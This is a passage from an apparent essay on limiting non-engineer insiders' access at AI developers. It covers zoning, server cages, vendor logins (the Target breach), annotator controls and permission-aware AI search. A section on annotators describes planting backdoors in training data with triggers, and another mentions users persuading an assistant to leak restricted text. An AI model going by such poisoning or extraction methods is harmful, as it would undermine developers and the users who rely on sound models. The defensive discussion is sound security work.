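Other changes remove things she could take or tamper with. The printer releases pages only when their owner is standing beside it, and confidential waste goes into a locked bin. The company disables unused USB ports so that storage devices won't work in them. That wouldn't stop a keylogger fitted between a keyboard and its computer, because the keyboard's port has to work. Level 3 therefore includes periodic inspections for keyloggers and hidden radios, in which staff sometimes take a machine apart. The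 company also sweeps meeting rooms for recorders.

The cleaner's AI assistant can still explain any photograph she brings home, but she has 95 percent fewer whiteboards to photograph, and she would have to photograph them in front of the people who wrote on them. At level 4 she couldn't bring her phone in, because everyone who enters a designated secure area, including researchers, leaves personal electronics outside.

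If clearing up takes each of the 40 researchers five minutes a day, together they will spend about 830 hours a year on it, nearly half of one person's working time. That time is worth spending only on floors where people do valuable work, which is another reason to divide the office into zones.

Guards' access is harder to limit, because the company needs them at night and needs them to open doors in an emergency. It can let a guard's badge open the research floor at any hour but alert someone outside the building whenever he uses it there. It can also store camera footage where guards can't alter it. The security supervisor in the Sumitomo case interfered with the bank's cameras.

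### Cages, drives and servers in the data center

Technicians have to touch the servers, but a data center can lock each customer's machines in a metal cage and let a technician's badge open it only for an approved repair. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add sensors at level 4 that detect when someone opens or moves a rack. Ordinary repairs will set off these sensors throughout the day, and a guard who receives 40 alarms from repairs and one from an unapproved opening may well miss the unapproved one. If the system first removes every alarm that matches an approved job, the guard only has to check the unapproved opening.

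Operators can also destroy failed drives inside the building, so that nobody has a legitimate reason to carry a drive out and exit searches become much simpler. Staff should match the serial number of each destroyed drive against the list of installed drives. Counting the drives would reveal thefts that a glance at the cabinet would miss. The welder who stole drives from Navy ships, for example, put the empty trays back in place.

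Verified startup protects against tampering with a server's software. When the machine starts, a chip checks the firmware and operating system against approved versions, and a separate system releases the key to the stored weights only if they match. A technician could use AI to write altered firmware and install it, but the server then couldn't decrypt the weights. The check wouldn't detect a device like the one in the TEE.fail attack, which sits in a memory slot and leaves the software unchanged, so the operator also needs the cage, a second person present whenever a server is open, and occasional inspections.

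A cloud company can also build servers that have no login for its own administrators. Administrators restart, update or move a machine with a short list of logged commands, none of which displays the customer's data. Even with AI's help, an administrator would still have no command for reading the server's memory. The customer has to trust the company's account of the design or pay an outside specialist to check it. Engineers also have fewer ways to investigate an unusual fault, so some repairs will take longer.

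When a supplier's engineer needs deeper access, someone who understands the work has to watch. Microsoft's digital escorts often lacked that understanding. An employer could test escorts by having an engineer propose a harmless but incorrect command during a practice session. An escort who pastes it in without questioning it isn't ready to supervise real maintenance.

### The Target breach and vendors' logins

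In late 2013, thieves stole data on about 40 million payment cards from Target, a US retail chain. They got into Target's network with a login belonging to Fazio Mechanical Services, a small refrigeration and heating contractor in Pennsylvania. Fazio said it used its connection to Target only for electronic billing, contracts and project management, in a statement republished by the blogger Dissent (2014), *Statement on Target data breach by HVAC vendor Fazio Mechanical Services*.

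Nobody has suggested that Fazio's staff took part. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on press accounts and expert analyses, says that thieves apparently stole the login with infected emails at least two months earlier. They reached Target's internal network by November 12 and had malware on most of its cash registers by November 30. Target's security software reportedly sent urgent alerts as the thieves installed programs to send the data out, but the security team did not respond. The Justice Department told Target about the theft on December 12.

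It isn't publicly known how the thieves got from a contractor's login to the registers, but they may have had many routes. Days after announcing the breach, Target hired Verizon to test its network. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained the confidential results, which Target would neither confirm nor deny. Once inside the network, Verizon's consultants found "no controls limiting their access to any system". They took over a deli scale in one store and used it to communicate with the cash registers in another. They also cracked 86 percent of the company's 547,470 passwords within a week.

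The consultants had much less success when they tried to break in from the internet in February 2014, and did not gain control of any system they tested. By then Target had fairly strong external defenses, but these don't stop an insider or somebody with an insider's login.

A billing clerk at a contractor like Fazio would have had a legitimate login to the same part of the network. In 2013 she probably wouldn't have known how to get from the billing system to the cash registers. An AI agent could now look for a route for her, and in a network like the one Verizon described it might well find one. If Target had kept its billing system completely separate from its registers, neither the clerk nor the agent would have had a route to find. In 2017 Target paid $18.5 million to settle with 47 states and the District of Columbia and agreed to separate card data from the rest of its network, according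 to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Conn. Leads $18.5M Settlement with Target Corporation over 2013 Data Breach* (2017).

A customer can't rely on its suppliers' own security. Fazio said its measures were "in full compliance with industry practices" (ACHR News, 2014). But the Senate Commerce Committee relays an account from investigators that Fazio used a free anti-malware program meant for individuals, which didn't scan continuously. An AI developer will have dozens of suppliers and can't inspect them all closely, but it can decide what each supplier's logins can access.

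A supplier should work in a separate environment that contains only what its job requires. Each of its workers should have their own account, so that logged activity can be traced to a person instead of just a company. Access should also expire. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tie administrators' rights to a specific request and remove them automatically afterward. If a cooling engineer needs access for three hours a week, an account that works only during approved visits is usable less than 2 percent of the time.

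Access to unreleased models needs the same limits. Level 1 already calls for strong login checks on any internal test model reachable from the internet. With those checks, a contractor who guesses the model's address would still need an account with permission to use that model.

A later breach at one of OpenAI's suppliers shows how narrower access can limit the damage. In November 2025 intruders copied data from Mixpanel, which analyzed how customers used OpenAI's programming interface. They got names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no passwords, payment details or records of customers' requests, according to Rambler's *OpenAI предупредила об утечке данных некоторых пользователей ChatGPT*. Mixpanel presumably never had the data that wasn't taken. The stolen details were still useful for writing convincing scam emails, and OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel in its live services.

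### Limiting one annotator's influence

A developer can't cut off annotators' access to the training data, because supplying data is their job, but it can limit how much any one of them changes. Suppose it sends each comparison to three annotators chosen at random from 200 and keeps the majority's answer. If each comparison went to only one annotator, five colluding annotators would decide about 2,500 out of 100,000. With three votes, they would control the answer only when at least two of them received the same comparison, which would happen about 150 times.

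Majority voting among three annotators triples the number of labels the developer pays for. It also works less well on close questions, because a dishonest annotator decides the result when the two honest ones disagree.

The developer can't settle written answers by vote, but it can have one person write the question, another answer it, and a third review both. To plant a backdoor, a saboteur usually needs a trigger in the question and bad behavior in the answer, and under this split he would control only one of these. Someone who writes only questions also doesn't need to see the instructions for answers, so he could leak less.

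Capping how many examples each person can contribute helps against attacks that need a fixed number of examples. If an attack needed 250 and the cap were 100, at least three people would have to cooperate, since saboteurs who had never met would be unlikely to choose the same trigger. But collecting 100,000 examples would then require the firm to train 1,000 annotators, instead of 200 contributing 500 each. The cap also fails if one person can open several accounts, so the developer needs a reliable record of who produced each example.

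None of these measures depends on annotators being unskilled. An annotator with an excellent AI assistant still has one vote in three, half of each example and a limit of 100.

### Wide access inside OpenAI

In November 2026, Reuters reported that some OpenAI employees had complained for years about how much their colleagues could see. According to the account in The Indian Express, five people familiar with the company's practices said it had stored most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could read technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Some employees had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

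Reuters describes the repository as dense and complicated, which may have deterred some attackers in the past, but adds that AI agents can now sift through that much material. If the complexity did deter attackers, it served OpenAI as an ignorance-based control, whether or not anyone planned it.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository excludes the model weights and some of the company's code. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive work, and one of the five people confirmed this. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the program "doing its job". One source said OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure in August.

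After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced another internal "security sprint" in early November. OpenAI said in a post, reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, that researchers from Cathedral Systems would help test its defenses. About a week earlier, Cathedral had said that it had hacked into Anthropic's systems and read staff discussions on Slack.

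The warnings come from unnamed people and mostly concern staff who could open the code, a group that probably excluded receptionists and recruiters. An earlier incident, in 2023, is more relevant to office staff. An outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If both statements are right, every employee with a Slack account could have read those details.

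### Search tools and AI assistants

An internal AI assistant makes wide access more dangerous because users no longer have to search for documents themselves. In the OpenAI recording case, according to a court filing, Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Without the tool, he would have had to know where such documents were or spend a long time searching.

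Suppose a company has 100,000 shared documents and has left 500 of them open to all staff by mistake. An employee who opened 50 documents at random each day would find one of the 500 about every four days, and might not recognize it. An AI assistant could search all 100,000 in minutes and explain the matches.

AI assistants that answer questions from a company's documents usually rely on an index, and the program that builds it may have permission to read everything. If the assistant answers from the whole index, each user effectively has that program's permissions. The assistant should instead search only the documents the user is allowed to open. Telling the model to keep secrets isn't an adequate substitute, because the restricted text would already be in the model's input and a user might persuade it to reveal some of that text.

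The same rule has to apply to anything the assistant produces. If it summarizes a restricted document, the summary needs the same restrictions, or a colleague could find the contents by searching for the summary. Access is harder to restrict once a model has been trained on internal documents, because nobody can reliably withhold one document's contents from one user afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend reviewing any such training on sensitive material and keeping the resulting model inside the same security boundary.

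Even an assistant that follows permissions perfectly will show a recruiter any research folder that somebody shared too widely, so a developer should correct its permissions before introducing the assistant. To find the mistakes, the developer could log in as an ordinary office worker and ask the assistant for the company's most sensitive research.

Support staff need a different limit, since they can't work without customers' records. The software can let a support agent open a customer's record only while handling that customer's request. The agent could still photograph the record on the screen, but couldn't choose whom to look up, and would have to handle 200 requests to photograph 200 customers' records in a day.

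### RAND's compartments and what they cost

Dividing information among the researchers themselves is more expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call each separated area of research a compartment and illustrate their five levels with an imaginary company. One team at the company has a training recipe that saves a lot of computing power, and Dr. Chen, on another team, needs to know how the recipe depends on the training data.

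| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She opens the full recipe, as any employee with a login could | Minimal |
| 2 | The other team's leader sends a summary at her manager's request | Minimal |
| 3 | A researcher cleared for the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques; the system logs the transfer and raises an alert | Noticeable limits on flexibility |
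| 4 | Two people approve the transfer, her copy carries a unique mark, and each team's data has its own encryption keys | Significantly more friction, including limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | Staff carry the summary between isolated facilities under a two-person rule; she never learns who wrote it | Severe limits, with no exceptions even when systems are down |

The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for office staff. At level 1, a recruiting assistant could open the same recipe as Dr. Chen. At level 2, managers share sensitive research only with people who need it, and account permissions follow each person's job. Removing recruiters' access to the recipe delays no experiments. But level 2 depends heavily on managers' discipline, and a careless manager can still share a folder too widely. Level 3 adds systems that enforce the boundaries automatically.

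Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the costs but don't estimate them in hours or dollars. As a rough example, if other teams send 30 requests a week and each summary takes two hours, the team with the recipe loses 60 hours a week, or about 15 percent of a ten-person team's working time. The heaviest burden would therefore fall on the people with the most useful secrets.

Several of the conventional cybersecurity experts RAND consulted doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against states. The two sides largely agreed on the facts about the broader tradeoff between security and productivity, but disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified the disruption.

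Companies can reach a higher level in some areas before others. According to Ferra.ru's *OpenAI усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа*, OpenAI allowed only approved staff to discuss its o1 model during development, and only in some parts of the office. It also kept critical systems offline and put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, measures that resemble RAND's fourth level. If the people who spoke to Reuters are right, other parts of the company were much more open.

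### Controls for each group

| Group | Normal reach | Main controls | What AI undermines | What still protects the developer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaners, guards, maintenance crews | Rooms, desks, bins | Zones, clean desks, cleaning in staffed hours | Not knowing which papers matter | Little to photograph, and people nearby | Minutes a day per researcher |
| Data-center technicians | Servers and drives | Cages, on-site destruction, verified startup | Not understanding the software | No keys or administrator's account | Slower repairs, sometimes a second person |
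| Suppliers and cloud operators with remote logins | The systems they maintain | Separate environments, expiring accounts | Not knowing how to get further | No route from the login to the weights | Setup for each supplier, harder fault-finding |
| Annotators | Instructions, model answers, training examples | Duplicate labels, split tasks, caps | Weak writing, lack of time | Other people's votes and the limit per person | Up to three times as many labels |
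| Outside evaluators | Unreleased models | Permission for each model, closed test systems | Not knowing how to attack a target | No connection to real targets | Setup and checking for each test |
| Office and support staff | Shared documents, chat, customer records | Closed folders, search that follows permissions | Not knowing where to look or what it means | No permission to open the file | Mostly the work of correcting permissions |

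The table holds only if the controls work as intended. A cage gives little protection if a technician props it open during a busy shift, and so does an expiring account if somebody keeps renewing it. Developers should test the controls from the position of the people they restrict, for example by giving a tester a cleaner's badge, an office worker's account and a good AI agent for a week.

### Slower work and unequal treatment

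Most controls on non-engineers would barely slow research, because a recruiter doesn't need the training recipe and a cooling contractor doesn't need a permanent login. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. He has a point about restricting what researchers can see of other teams' work, since they often make progress by combining ideas from several teams.

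A cleaner might fairly object that she loses her key to the research floor while an engineer, who could copy far more, keeps his access to the code. Public cases support her objection. The man charged over the recorder at OpenAI was an engineer, and in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology to benefit China.

The invented model of insider attacks used earlier is another reason to limit engineers' reach next. In the model, once a company has closed its research folders to other staff, halving their remaining reach would prevent 0.0075 successful attacks a year. Halving the engineers' reach would prevent 0.0375, five times as many. It would also slow research much more, which may be why companies are tempted to restrict only the cleaners.

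As with vetting, rules based on places and systems are fairer than rules based on job titles. If phones are banned from a room, the ban should cover the chief executive too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply exit searches at level 4 to both employees and visitors. Searching only contractors' bags would insult them and miss anything engineers carried out. Taking away a cleaner's key also protects her, because nobody can suspect her of planting a recorder in a room she couldn't enter.
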